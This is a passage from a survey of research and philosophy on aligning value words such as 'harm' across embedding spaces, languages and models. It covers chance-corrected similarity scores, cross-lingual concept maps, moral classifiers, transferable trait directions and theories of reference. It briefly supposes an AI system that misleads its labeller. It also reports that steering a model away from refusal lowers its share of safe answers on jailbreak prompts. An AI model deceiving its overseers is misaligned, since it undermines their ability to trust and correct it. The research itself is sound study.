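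*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) raises a different problem, that some scores are high by chance. For two unrelated sets of vectors with $n$ items and $d$ dimensions, the expected CKA grows roughly in proportion to $d/n$, and in the original setting $d$ was up to eight times $n$. Researchers also compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score, which favours models with more layers.

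Their correction is to shuffle the captions, repeat the whole calculation, and do this many times. This gives a threshold $\tau$ that shuffled data exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. A real score $s$, on a scale where 1 is perfect, then becomes

$$\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},$$

or zero if $s$ is below the threshold. A score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 shrinks to 0.17.

After this correction, the correlation between CKA and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed at about 0.85. A measure that also compares the distances to nearby items showed no agreement. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is still coarse, so the remaining agreement is the same broad overlap they found.

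In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that CKA, unlike shared neighbours, covers the whole collection and depends on distances. To separate these two differences, they used a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. They counted the links that the image tree and the text tree share, ignoring the lengths of the links. After the correction for chance, all 204 combinations of models shared more links than expected, and more capable models generally shared more.

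They then weighted each shared link by how closely its lengths in the two spaces matched. When a 10 per cent difference in length cut the weight to a little over a third, the score fell to 35 per cent of its previous value for trees and 39 per cent for neighbours. Some decline is inevitable under a stricter rule, so it is more informative that the advantage of more capable models also shrank as the rule became stricter.

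This supports the claim that models agree about which items are related more than about exact distances. It is weaker evidence of agreement across the whole collection, because a spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. That may be why the tree scores and neighbour scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.968). You and colleagues used the same 1,024 items, so the objection about small collections applies to their result too.

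The critics disagree about what to call the structure that image and text models share, but their measurements are compatible. Models trained separately on images and text group things in similar ways, and in a sparse collection an item often has the same neighbours in both. The distances between items don't match closely, and neither do the nearest neighbours in a dense collection.

### When the distinction is a fine one

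A designer who wants to fix the meaning of "harm" could probably use a coarse match to distinguish a poisoning from a picnic. It would be harder to distinguish a boxing match from an assault, or a painful vaccination from a painful injection given without consent, because each pair involves similar people doing similar things. A map could put all four in the right region but in the wrong order, and testing it on poisonings and picnics would not reveal the error.

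More pairs don't necessarily fix this if the method can only rotate one space onto the other, because rotation leaves their shapes different. The map that Yin and colleagues fitted to 41,391 true pairs still ranked between three and four of every 1,000 captions above the right one. CLIP does better partly because its training on pairs shapes both spaces. A few anchors can be enough to find the right overall map, but fine distinctions in an area seem to need either a shared structure that is already accurate there or training that changes it.

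The designers may be in a better position than these experiments suggest, because both their examples and the model's training material are text. When Koepke and colleagues compared six language models on captions, the models ordered items within a single category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But those captions described photographs of ordinary objects, and the models had probably learned from much of the same text. Their agreement doesn't show that they would distinguish a boxing match from an assault as the designers would.

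## Do value words keep the same structure across languages and models?

An anchor for one concept helps place another only if both spaces relate the two concepts in the same way. The experiments on translation and images mostly reported one score for a whole vocabulary, so a method could do well overall and still misplace words like "harm" and "fair".

### Abstract and physical concepts

In *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, Peng and Søgaard (2024) scored abstract and physical concepts separately. They took 4,397 noun concepts from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning and has linked versions in many languages. Each concept had a word in English, French, Romanian, Basque, Finnish, Japanese and Thai. About 1,900 were abstract, such as happiness, and the rest were physical, such as vehicle.

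They tested ten language models, each trained on many languages. To get a vector for a concept, they asked the model to summarise it in one word and recorded the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. They then fitted an orthogonal map from each language to English, using 3,000 anchors (half abstract, half physical), and tested it on the other 1,397 concepts. The P@1 scores for two of the larger models, in per cent, were:

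| Language | Llama2-13B, abstract | Llama2-13B, physical | mT0-xxl, abstract | mT0-xxl, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 63.5 | 50.1 | 59.9 | 46.8 |
| Romanian | 46.1 | 33.4 | 49.9 | 41.3 |
| Basque | 17.4 | 14.1 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| Finnish | 21.0 | 18.6 | 38.9 | 37.2 |
| Japanese | 26.0 | 23.4 | 38.4 | 36.3 |
| Thai | 2.2 | 1.9 | 34.4 | 28.6 |

Abstract concepts did better in every row, which is surprising if pointing at things keeps meanings aligned. But when the researchers instead averaged the vectors inside a model called Aya101, Japanese physical concepts scored higher (36.5 per cent) than abstract ones (33.7 per cent).

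The abstract words were more ambiguous than the physical ones, with an average of 2.9 senses against 2.0, but they were also more common. The median abstract word appeared 12,787 times in the English Wikipedia, and the median physical word 5,122 times. Peng and Søgaard conclude that frequency explains the difference. That is plausible, but they didn't compare abstract and physical words of equal frequency, and in the experiments on photographs, common words were harder to match than rare ones.

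Distant languages did worse, as they had with older word spaces. The amount of text can't be the whole reason. Llama2-13B did less than half as well on Japanese as on French, although Japanese has almost as much text in a large web corpus that Peng and Søgaard use as a guide. It did only about half as well on Finnish as on Romanian, although Finnish has about 70 per cent as much text in that corpus.

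The effect of the anchors depended on the vectors. For one of the smaller models, BLOOMZ-3B, 1,000 anchors raised the French score from 19 to 52 per cent, and another 2,000 raised it only to 54. With Aya101's averaged vectors, French already scored 54 per cent before any mapping, and a map fitted to 1,000 anchors lowered it to 48. A single network had learned both languages together, so the anchors had little left to correct.

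Peng and Søgaard also fitted maps to all the concepts, including the test ones, and took the high scores as a sign of near-isomorphism. The scores are weak evidence of this because Llama2-13B's vectors have more dimensions (5,120) than there are concepts, which lets a rotation line up even unrelated sets of vectors quite well.

Peng and Søgaard give no separate score for words that express an evaluation. This is the bigger limitation for the designers, because abstract words also include numbers and months, which aren't value-laden.

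### Where value words fall

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) do single out values in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*. They compared 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages, using known translations and separately trained word spaces. For each pair of languages, they found a word's 100 nearest neighbours in one language, looked up their translations in the other, and correlated the word's similarities to its neighbours across the two languages. They then repeated this in the other direction and averaged the two correlations.

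English "beautiful" and French "beau" match badly on this test. The nearest neighbours of "beautiful" include "colourful" (0.55) and "love" (0.53), but their French translations are much further from "beau" (0.22 and 0.32). The nearest neighbours of "beau" are the words for brother and father, probably because the French for brother-in-law is "beau-frère". The mismatch may therefore come from how French names relatives, not from what French speakers find beautiful.

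Value words matched less well than most. Of the 21 subject areas, "social and political relations" ranked fourteenth and "emotions and values" fifteenth, ahead of motion and household items. Words for quantity, time and kinship matched best, with scores of 0.49 to 0.84 for the top words. "Dog" scored 0.37 and "sad" 0.32. These scores are better than they look, because even English words compared across two English corpora averaged only 0.53.

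Thompson and colleagues think that numbers and kinship terms match well across languages because they form tight systems. "Five" relates to "ten" much as "cinco" relates to "diez", whatever else differs between English and Spanish, and a few distinctions, such as sex and generation, organise the words for close relatives. Value words don't seem to have a comparable system that would fix how far "unfair" is from "cruel".

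They also found that languages matched better when their speakers had more similar cultures, as measured by 92 traits such as marriage customs and ways of getting food. This held after they allowed for geography and shared history. But for emotion words, which did mismatch across languages on their measure, the link with culture was among the weakest and was not statistically significant.

A word's concreteness made no clear difference in this study. In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) did find a difference. They sorted thousands of words into ten groups by concreteness and compared the distances between words in each group across 35 languages. The distances agreed more in the more concrete groups, with a correlation of 0.82 between concreteness and agreement. The researchers had expected more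 agreement for domains like food and the body than for concepts like "injustice" and "democracy".

The three studies measure different things. Peng and Søgaard counted how often a map found the right word, and their abstract words had an advantage because they were common. Thompson and colleagues compared each word with its closest neighbours. Lewis and colleagues also included distant words, which would reveal differences that can't be seen from close neighbours alone. For example, "injustice" may keep close neighbours such as "oppression" from one language to the next, while the whole group sits in a different place relative to other words.

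Lewis and colleagues found this pattern across the vocabulary. Words within a cluster, such as those for religion or astronomy, were related to each other in similar ways, while the distances between clusters varied more. The pattern appeared even in English essays by learners with 35 different native languages, who were all using the same English words. This is a problem for a concept like harm, which covers bodies, money, reputations and feelings. If anchors all come from one of these areas, they may do little to show where the others belong.

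Emotion words show what structure thousands of languages might share. Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019) studied 2,474 languages in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, far more than have enough text for a word space. They used colexification, where a language uses one word for two related concepts, as English uses "funny" for both amusing and odd. Which emotions shared a word varied a good deal between language families, though nearby families were more alike. But they found that in every family the main distinctions were between pleasant and unpleasant emotions, and between emotions that stir the body up and those that don't.

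Nobody has shown on this scale that value words behave like emotion words. If they do, a few anchors might be enough to tell good from bad in any language, but they would be less reliable for telling one kind of bad from another.

### A different meaning or a different opinion?

Suppose two people disagree about whether a boxer harms his opponent. One of them uses "harm" for any injury, and the other uses it only for injuries the victim didn't agree to. Once they notice this, they may find that they have no quarrel about boxing. Now suppose they both call the injury harm, but only one of them thinks that boxing is wrong. They mean the same thing by "harm" and have different moral opinions. (Philosophers argue about a harder case, Moral Twin Earth, in which it is unclear which kind of difference is at issue.)

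A word space doesn't separate what a word means from what speakers think of the thing it names. If the speakers of one language mostly condemn boxing and the speakers of another mostly admire it, "boxing" will have different neighbours in the two spaces, even if every word means the same in both languages. The comparisons by Thompson and Lewis and their colleagues have this problem. Colexification is closer to pure word meaning, because it depends on which concepts share a name and not on what people write about them, but it records the history of a vocabulary more than its current use.

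Recent studies of moral text seem to conflict. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) used a language model to translate about 50,000 English social media posts into Polish. People had already labelled the English posts by the moral concerns they expressed: care (which includes harm), fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Skórski then trained simple classifiers to detect each concern and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random post with the label above a random post without it.

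The Polish classifiers did almost as well as the English ones. On the Reddit posts, care scored 0.850 in English and 0.843 in Polish, and fairness 0.776 and 0.771. Authority had the largest gap, 0.016 on Reddit and 0.019 on Twitter.

This shows that a Polish translation still contains the cues that an English-speaking annotator responded to, but not that Poles would have applied the same labels, because no Polish speaker relabelled the posts. Skórski acknowledges this, but also attributes the gap for authority to a cultural difference in how Poles express it. The design can't establish that, because English speakers wrote the posts, so the translations contain little evidence of how Poles talk about authority. The test was also an easy one for shared structure, because the vectors came from LaBSE, a model trained to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors, and each classifier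 had thousands of labels to learn from.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found much larger differences when the language of the prompt changed. The researchers gave 13 openly available models moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and asked whether an action was permissible. A check suggested that the translations mostly kept the dilemmas' meaning, but the models' verdicts still changed between languages.

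One explanation is that a model prompted in Hindi takes on the moral opinions of Hindi speakers. Farid and colleagues could test this, because one of their datasets has labels from native speakers of each language. If the explanation were right, the models should have agreed with each group about equally well. Their F1 scores, which measure agreement with the labels and have a maximum of 1, were:

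| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The Hindi score is very low. On yes-or-no questions with evenly split answers, a model that always gave the same answer would score 0.33. A set of Chinese dilemmas with Chinese labels gave a similar picture, since the models agreed with the labels slightly more in Russian than in Chinese. This looks less like a change of moral outlook than like models that are worse at the task in some languages. (Native annotators may also have agreed with one another less in some languages, which would lower the best possible score.)

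The models' explanations varied less across languages than their verdicts did. In the one model Farid and colleagues examined closely, weighing consequences was the most common approach in five of the six languages, while Hindi answers relied more on duties. This is also evidence against a complete change of moral opinion between languages, as far as a model's stated reasons can be trusted.

The native labels therefore help separate local opinion from poor performance, but not either one from differences in word meaning, because the models gave only an overall verdict. A model's Hindi word for "permissible" might cover fewer cases than its English one, and the scores would look the same as if the difference came from opinion or performance.

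Changing the language can also change the situation that a model's answer assumes. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, gave five models 20 ordinary requests for advice in six languages. None of the requests mentioned a culture. The researchers then translated the answers into English, and another model could still usually match them to the culture associated with the original language. If a model's answers assume an Indian family when the question is in Hindi, its moral advice might differ even though its values and the meaning of its words stay the same.

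None of these studies asked both whether anyone was harmed and whether the act was wrong. A better design would put both questions to bilingual people in each of their languages. If only their answers about harm changed with the language, that would suggest a difference in the words, because the same person is unlikely to change moral opinions between questionnaires. The same pair of questions would work for models.

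### Carrying a trait from one model to another

Agreement between models may matter more to the designers than agreement between languages. If they have worked out how one model represents harmful requests, they would like to find the same representation in the next model without labelling everything again.

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, tried this with ten traits and five models: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma. In each source model, they averaged the internal vectors for 100 prompts that show a trait and subtracted the average for 100 that don't, which gave a direction $v$ in that model's space. Directions from two models can't be compared directly because the spaces can differ, even in their number of dimensions.

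Anchors solve this problem. Kim and Han gave every model the same unlabelled prompts, centred the resulting vectors and scaled them to length 1. If these vectors are the rows of a matrix $A$, then $Av$ lists how similar the trait's direction is to each anchor. The lists are comparable across models, just as Kordes and Dorent's similarity lists were comparable across photographs and captions. Averaging the lists from the source models gives a shared list $c$, and the direction in a new model is

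$$v_{\text{new}}=A_{\text{new}}^{\top}c .$$

This adds up the new model's anchor vectors, giving more weight to those that lie along the trait in the other models.

They trained trait classifiers on similar lists for individual prompts in the source models, then applied the classifiers to the new model. With Mistral as the new model and 75 anchors, the classifiers picked the right trait out of ten for 83.2 per cent of prompts. The average AUROC for detecting a given trait in a prompt was 0.952. Using 600 anchors raised these figures only to 84.3 per cent and 0.959.

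Identifying each trait took 200 labelled prompts, and the 75 anchor prompts only transferred the result. The anchors weren't a neutral selection, since 30 of them came from collections of unsafe or toxic material, where several of the traits appear.

Five of the traits are clearly value-laden: refusal (which Kim and Han define by harmful requests), toxicity, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and bias about gender and race. Sentiment and emotion are borderline, because recognising that a reviewer liked a film doesn't require an evaluation of the film. Maths, science and factual questions are not value-laden. With 300 anchors and each model taking a turn as the new one, the AUROC scores were:

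| Trait | Average of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Toxicity | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Sycophancy | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gender bias | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Racial bias | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Sentiment | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Emotion (anger or joy) | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Maths | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Science | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.83 |

In the first four models, the value-laden traits transferred about as well as the others. Some of these scores are inflated, though. The toxic examples were online comments and the non-toxic ones were news articles, so a classifier could get a perfect score by recognising news. The refusal result is more convincing because both kinds of request came from the same collection.

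The refusal direction also did well on one new test set (0.96) but fell to 0.81 on another, JailbreakBench. Kim and Han attribute part of the drop to borderline requests that JailbreakBench labels harmless, such as one for a story whose main character uses heroin. The direction carried over, but it was least reliable on borderline requests. The classifier had a similar problem with the two kinds of bias. It could tell biased prompts from unbiased ones, but when it had to name the trait in Mistral, it labelled nearly all the racial bias as something else, mostly gender bias.

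Even models of similar size and purpose don't always share the same structure. For Gemma, the ten-way classifier was right on only 16 per cent of prompts, against 10 per cent for guessing. Someone with a new model and no labelled examples couldn't know in advance whether it would behave like Mistral or like Gemma.

Kim and Han also tested whether the directions affect a model's behaviour by adding them to Mistral's internal state as it answered. The directions did have an effect for refusal. On JailbreakBench, a safety classifier judged 33 per cent of Mistral's ordinary answers safe. The share rose to 65 per cent when they pushed the model towards refusal and fell to 22 per cent when they pushed it away.

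By contrast, the transferred direction gave no real control over gender bias in Mistral's answers, although the matching classifier detected gender bias in prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. The test used questions whose text doesn't give the answer, and counted how often Mistral picked a person anyway. It did so 25 per cent of the time normally, 44 per cent after a push towards bias, and 32 per cent after a push away from it. A random direction had nearly the same effect (40 and 31 per cent). Mistral's own gender-bias direction, computed from labelled examples, didn't work properly either, so the transfer did not cause the failure.

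## Does a correct match settle what a value word refers to?

Suppose someone had a map that paired every English word, including "harm" and "fair", with its correct Spanish translation. In the 1970s and 1980s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that even a perfect match like this does not settle what any of the words refer to.

### Swapping cats with cherries

Imagine a world that contains only a cat, a mat, a cherry and a tree. The cat is on the mat, and nothing else is on anything. Now reinterpret the words like this:

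| Expression | Usually applies to | Now applies to |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | the cat | the cherry |
| "cherry" | the cherry | the cat |
| "mat" | the mat | the tree |
| "tree" | the tree | the mat |
| "is on" | the cat and the mat | the cherry and the tree |

"A cat is on a mat" is still true, because it is now about the cherry and the tree, and the new "is on" applies to them. "No cherry is on a tree" is also still true, because it is now about the cat and the mat, and the new "is on" doesn't apply to them.

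Button and Walsh (2016), in *Structure and Categoricity*, give the general recipe. Take any permutation $\pi$ of the things in the world, so that each thing goes to exactly one thing and none is left out. A name that referred to $a$ now refers to $\pi(a)$, and a relation word that applied to the pairs in $R$ now applies to

$$R'=\{(\pi(a),\pi(b)) : (a,b)\in R\}.$$

Under the swapped interpretation, every simple sentence keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from them with "not", "and", "some" or "all". According to Sud's *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, swapped interpretations can even preserve the conditions under which each sentence would be true. Two people could therefore agree about every sentence and still refer to different things with the same words.

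Putnam's problem is more general than the symmetry problem with "hot" and "cold". Swapping those two words worked only because it left the distances unchanged, and it stopped working when "wet" was moved. Putnam's swap also changes what the relation words stand for, so it works on any theory, however irregular.

Søgaard relies on this difference to defend the matching of embedding spaces. Since the 1920s, philosophers have objected that a shared structure is trivial, because anyone free to choose the relations can find the same structure in any large enough collection of things. Søgaard replies that nobody is free to choose them here, because the cosine measure is fixed in advance. That seems right for matching words to photographs, since a map that sends "cat" to photographs of cherries will usually get the distances wrong. But a fixed measure doesn't explain why closeness between word vectors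 should stand for similarity between animals. The likely explanation is that people wrote the text while dealing with animals, which is a fact about the text's origin rather than its structure.

### Causes and natural properties

An obvious reply to Putnam is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not cherries, cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this only adds a sentence to the theory. A permutation can also reinterpret "cause" so that the new sentence is true when "cat" refers to cherries. For the same reason, he called any other constraint an opponent might state "just more theory".

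Many philosophers reject this move. Button and Walsh explain that if causation does fix reference, then giving the word "causation" another meaning is a misinterpretation. Similarly, a rope holds a dog to a post whether or not anyone says "the dog is tied up", and it still holds the dog if someone gives "tied" another meaning.

But this reply requires a causal link between a word and what it refers to, and Button and Walsh point out that such a link is hard to find for a number word such as "27". Value words seem to fall between number words and words with a clear causal link. Injuries cause people to say "harm", but it is less clear that goodness causes anyone to say "good", since the kindness or relief they are responding to might be the whole cause.

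The philosopher David Lewis suggested another answer, that some properties are more eligible to be referred to than others. In Sud's statement of the resulting theory, called reference magnetism, each interpretation is scored on fit and eligibility. An interpretation fits better the more it agrees with how people are disposed to use their sentences. It is more eligible the more it assigns words natural properties, which mark real similarities between things. The correct interpretation has the best combination of the two. The swapped interpretation of "a cat is on a mat" fits perfectly, but it is less eligible because its "is on" refers to a contrived relation that holds between a cherry and a tree because of where a cat is.

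Eligibility also helps with a puzzle from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. "Quaddition" gives the same results as addition for ordinary numbers but gives 5 for extremely large ones. Nobody has added numbers that large, so everything people do with "plus" fits both. Lewis answers that "plus" means addition because addition is the more natural of the two. The designers' twenty cases raise the same problem, because any finite list of labels also fits a deviant concept that differs only outside the list.

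Sud accepts an argument that Lewis didn't hold this theory himself and offered it only to people who shared some of Putnam's assumptions. Sud also argues that natural properties aren't enough, because the indeterminacy returns, even for words like "dog", unless logical words such as "some" also have more and less natural candidate meanings. The designers have a more practical worry, which is that bodily injury may well be a more natural category than harm in their sense, in which case eligibility would favour the wrong concept.

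### What does pointing at a sample pick out?

If causes matter, anchors look like a good way to supply them, because they tie words to actual cases. Kripke described how a word like "gold" could get its reference this way. Somebody points to some items and says that gold is the kind of thing almost all of them are, where "almost" allows for a piece of fool's gold. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, notes that Sally Haslanger extends this account from natural kinds to social ones. On her view, a few clear examples can tie a word to an "objective type", so that it refers to everything of that type, even if nobody can state what membership requires. The designers hope to do something very similar with their twenty cases.

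Every sample belongs to many types. A gold ring is also a piece of metal, a piece of jewellery and something yellow, so pointing at it doesn't settle whether the speaker is naming it as gold or as metal. Philosophers call this the *qua* problem, from the Latin for "as".

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, makes the same point about water. Every sample of water that people have pointed to also contained oxygen, so the history of the word "water" can't explain why it refers to water and not to oxygen. Expert usage doesn't settle the matter either. Chemists don't call pure oxygen "water", but they use the word differently for different purposes. A chemist who asks for warm water to heat a flask will accept the usual mixture of isotopes, while one doing an isotope-sensitive study may need something more specific.

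More examples can rule out some unintended meanings. Someone can point to a flask of oxygen and say "not water". Similarly, the designers can include a fraud that hurts nobody physically and label it "harm", which rules out bodily injury as the intended meaning.

In W. V. Quine's best-known example, a linguist sees a rabbit run past and hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life". Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, so more pointing won't show which one the word means. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but she would first have to translate "same", and she could translate it to fit any of the three meanings.

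A cook who wants a rabbit can ignore Quine's alternative readings of "rabbit", because the cook would do the same thing under any of them. Some alternative readings of "harm" are more troublesome. If one person labels all the cases, "harm" and "what this person would label as harm" agree on every case she labels, even the ones she gets wrong. But a system that could mislead her would have reason to act differently depending on which of the two it had learned.

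### Defining moral words by one another

Perhaps moral words could get their reference from their relations to one another, without samples. Michael Smith raised a difficulty for this idea in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He had in mind definitions made by Lewis's method, which starts with the truisms accepted by people who understand a group of words. The method replaces each word in the group with a letter, then defines the word as whatever fills its place in the resulting pattern.

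Smith's main example was colour. Red things look red to normal people in good light, and red is more like orange than like yellow. If we replace the colour words with letters, we learn only that some property makes things look a certain way to normal people in good light, and that it is more like a second property than a third. Yellow fits this description as well as red does, because it is more like orange than like red. Smith called this the permutation problem, and thought moral words might have the same problem because people largely define them in terms of one another.

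A small moral vocabulary shows how this could happen. Suppose the only truisms are these:

- Nothing is both good and bad in the same respect.
- Good people tend to do good things, and bad people tend to do bad things.
- Preventing something good is bad, and preventing something bad is good.

Write $T(G,B)$ for these truisms with letters in place of "good" and "bad". Exchanging the letters gives the same three statements, so

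$$T(G,B)\ \text{is true exactly when}\ T(B,G)\ \text{is true}.$$

If goodness and badness fit the pattern, they also fit it when swapped, so that "good" refers to badness and "bad" to goodness. Unlike the reinterpretation in Putnam's argument, this swap leaves words such as "prevent" and "people" with their usual meanings, so one grounded example, such as a poisoning labelled "bad", is enough to rule it out.

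The philosopher Frank Jackson replied that ordinary moral truisms already do this. Some connect moral words to non-moral descriptions, such as the truism that deliberate killing is usually wrong. Others connect them to motivation, such as the truism that people who judge an act right usually have some desire to do it. Ordinary text contains many truisms of both kinds, so a model trained on it is unlikely to swap good and bad completely. The same reply works for colours, because real colours differ in brightness and saturation as well as hue, and these differences broke the symmetry in Xu and Kanan's experiment.

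Jackson's reply raises the further problem of which truisms belong to the definition. If "eating meat is wrong" is one of a vegetarian's truisms but not one of a butcher's, the two may be using "wrong" for different properties, in which case their argument about meat is a misunderstanding. Leaving out everything that people dispute avoids this result, but the remaining truisms may be too few to single out one property. Jackson took the definitions from the view people would hold after enough discussion, which works only if moral opinion converges, as he expected it to.

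### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used this kind of disagreement to argue against causal theories of moral reference, adapting a thought experiment of Putnam's. His Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes the same as H₂O. Before anyone knows chemistry, people on both planets say the same things about "water". Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept Putnam's verdict that the word still refers to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the substances in the word's history on each planet.

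This matters for alignment because texts from the two planets could have exactly the same structure, so even a perfect match between them could pair words that refer to different substances.

Horgan and Timmons's target was Richard Boyd, who held that "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of the word, much as "water" does. Their argument, in terms of "right", goes as follows:

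1. Suppose that on Earth, the property that regulates the use of "right" is roughly that of having the best overall results.
2. On Moral Twin Earth, people also use "right" to decide what to do and to praise and blame one another. But they feel guilt more readily than people on Earth and sympathy less readily, and the property that regulates their word is roughly that of keeping to certain duties, whatever the results.
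3. On Boyd's theory, the two words refer to different properties. If a visitor from Earth calls it right to kill one person to save five, and a local says it isn't, both could be speaking truly, and they don't really disagree.
4. But they do seem to disagree. Two people who discovered that they meant different liquids by "water" would drop the argument, while these two would carry on.
5. Causal regulation therefore doesn't fix what moral words mean.

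R. M. Hare had made a similar point in 1952. In his example, a missionary reaches an island where people use their word of praise for bold men who collect many scalps. He still translates the word as "good", because the islanders use it to commend people, and concludes that their standards differ from his.

One reply, from David Plunkett and Tim Sundell, is that people can disagree even when they use a word in different senses. The visitor and the local may be arguing about what to do, or about how people ought to use the word "right". This explains why they keep arguing, but it means they can both be correct about what they call "right", which some people find hard to accept.

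Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, appeal to eligibility. If one moral property were far more natural than its rivals and fit both communities' use of "right" tolerably well, the word would refer to that property in both communities. The visitor and the local would then disagree about the same thing, and at least one community would be making many mistakes. But defenders need a sense of "natural" in which a moral property counts as highly natural. Lewis's own standard came from fundamental physics, and every moral property is a long way from that. If two moral properties were about equally natural, the two communities could again be using "right" for different things.

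Ralph Wedgwood instead ties a word's reference to its role in deciding what to do. The two communities give "right" the same role, so their words refer to the same thing, even if different things regulate their use. If Wedgwood is correct, a program that only sorts cases lacks something that helps determine what "right" refers to, because its labels play no part in any decision about how to act.

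Horgan and Timmons instead concluded that moral judgements don't mainly describe anything. If so, there may be no property for "right" to refer to and no fact that would make a match correct. Janice Dowell doubts that the example shows much, because it relies on our intuitions about the words of a community whose language we don't speak.

Anchors don't settle this dispute. Suppose both communities give the same labels to twenty anchor cases, such as poisoning a well and returning a lost purse, even though different properties regulate their words. If someone then adds the case of killing one person to save five, their labels will differ. The new anchor shows that the communities use "right" differently, but not whether they mean different things by it or disagree about the same thing.

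### Do a language model's words refer?

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model's words refer to anything, and their theories give anchors very different jobs.

Søgaard thinks that shared structure can provide reference, at least the weak kind in which one representation refers to another. He adds a condition from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, that the correspondence must help explain why the system succeeds. Søgaard argues that models meet this condition because they compute with the similarities between vectors and perform better when their structure matches other representations more closely. On this view, an anchor matters only when structure leaves several matches open or favours a wrong one.

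Matching words by structure alone gives awkward results on both Twin Earths. It matches the two words for "water", although they refer to different substances. On Moral Twin Earth, people approve of different acts, so "right" would have somewhat different neighbours in their texts. This difference would count against a match, even though people seem to be disagreeing about the same thing. Søgaard's full position avoids the first problem by allowing external causes to fix reference too. He suggests that structure naturally fixes what colour words refer to, while the reference of proper names depends more on chains of communication. He doesn't say which of these fixes the reference of "good".

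Mandelkern and Linzen emphasise the chains that link words to what they refer to. They imagine that Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano, reads that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete and repeats it in a text message. The claim is false, since it was Gödel who proved this, but it is still about Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it wouldn't be about anyone. Luke's word refers because its history leads back to Peano, and a model's words come from text with the same kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models refer, only that learning from text alone is no obstacle.

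Kripke required a person who picks up a name to intend to use it as others do, and Ostertag doubts that models have such intentions. Koch replies that the purpose of the intention is to keep later uses in line with earlier ones, and that training does this for a model by making it continue text as people would. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, also thinks that a model's words can have meaning even if the model has no mind, because their meaning depends on a language that already exists.

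If the chain view is right, "harm" already refers to harm before the designers label anything. Their labels could still help select one inherited use among several, such as a lawyer's or a nurse's. They could also make the model better at recognising harm. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that people can refer to elms and beeches without being able to tell them apart, and a model could likewise refer to harm but sort the cases badly. Two communities could also share every anchor but mean different things by "good", because their words have different histories.

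Others think that reference comes from training on human feedback. Søgaard attributes this view to Patrick Butlin and to Coelho Mollo and Millière. On this view, the designers' labels matter most because they help create the link to the world. Søgaard objects that a model might already perform so well that feedback changes none of its weights. The models with and without feedback training would then be identical, but only the first would refer. He finds this absurd, but it may be less of a problem than he thinks, because reference could depend on a model's history. A forged banknote can be physically identical to a genuine one and differ only in where it came from.

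The *qua* problem is more serious for the feedback view. If raters reward answers that avoid harm, they also reward answers that avoid their own disapproval, so the rewards may fit either meaning. Two communities could give the same feedback on the same cases while caring about different things.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a model's words refer at all. They argue that meaning depends on a speaker's intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "a bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else assumes she means the cricket bat, but what she said still seems false, because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models have no such intentions, even implicit ones, because they learn only to predict tokens.

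One of their supporting arguments is weak. They say a model represents "bat" by the same vector in both senses, but this is true only of the vector it starts with. Mandelkern and Linzen cite evidence that the vectors a model computes in context form separate clusters for a word's different senses. But these clusters don't give the model intentions, so the main argument still holds.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that readers supply the apparent meaning of a model's output. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, readers take "bats" to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and informative. On this view, an added anchor changes which words the model produces, and so which interpretation is most useful to readers, but it doesn't give the words a reference. Two communities could interpret "good" differently in the same output without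 either misunderstanding the model.

The designers could still get what they want if this view is correct, because a program can sort cases as they would without referring to anything. But they have to decide how the model should treat their twenty labels, which would look the same on either of two readings of "harm". If "harm" means whatever the designers call harm, the labels can't be wrong, but if it means a type that the cases belong to, as in Kripke's account of gold, one of the labels could be a mistake, like fool's gold labeled as gold, and a good learner should sometimes overrule it.

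## How do models extend values taught by a few examples?

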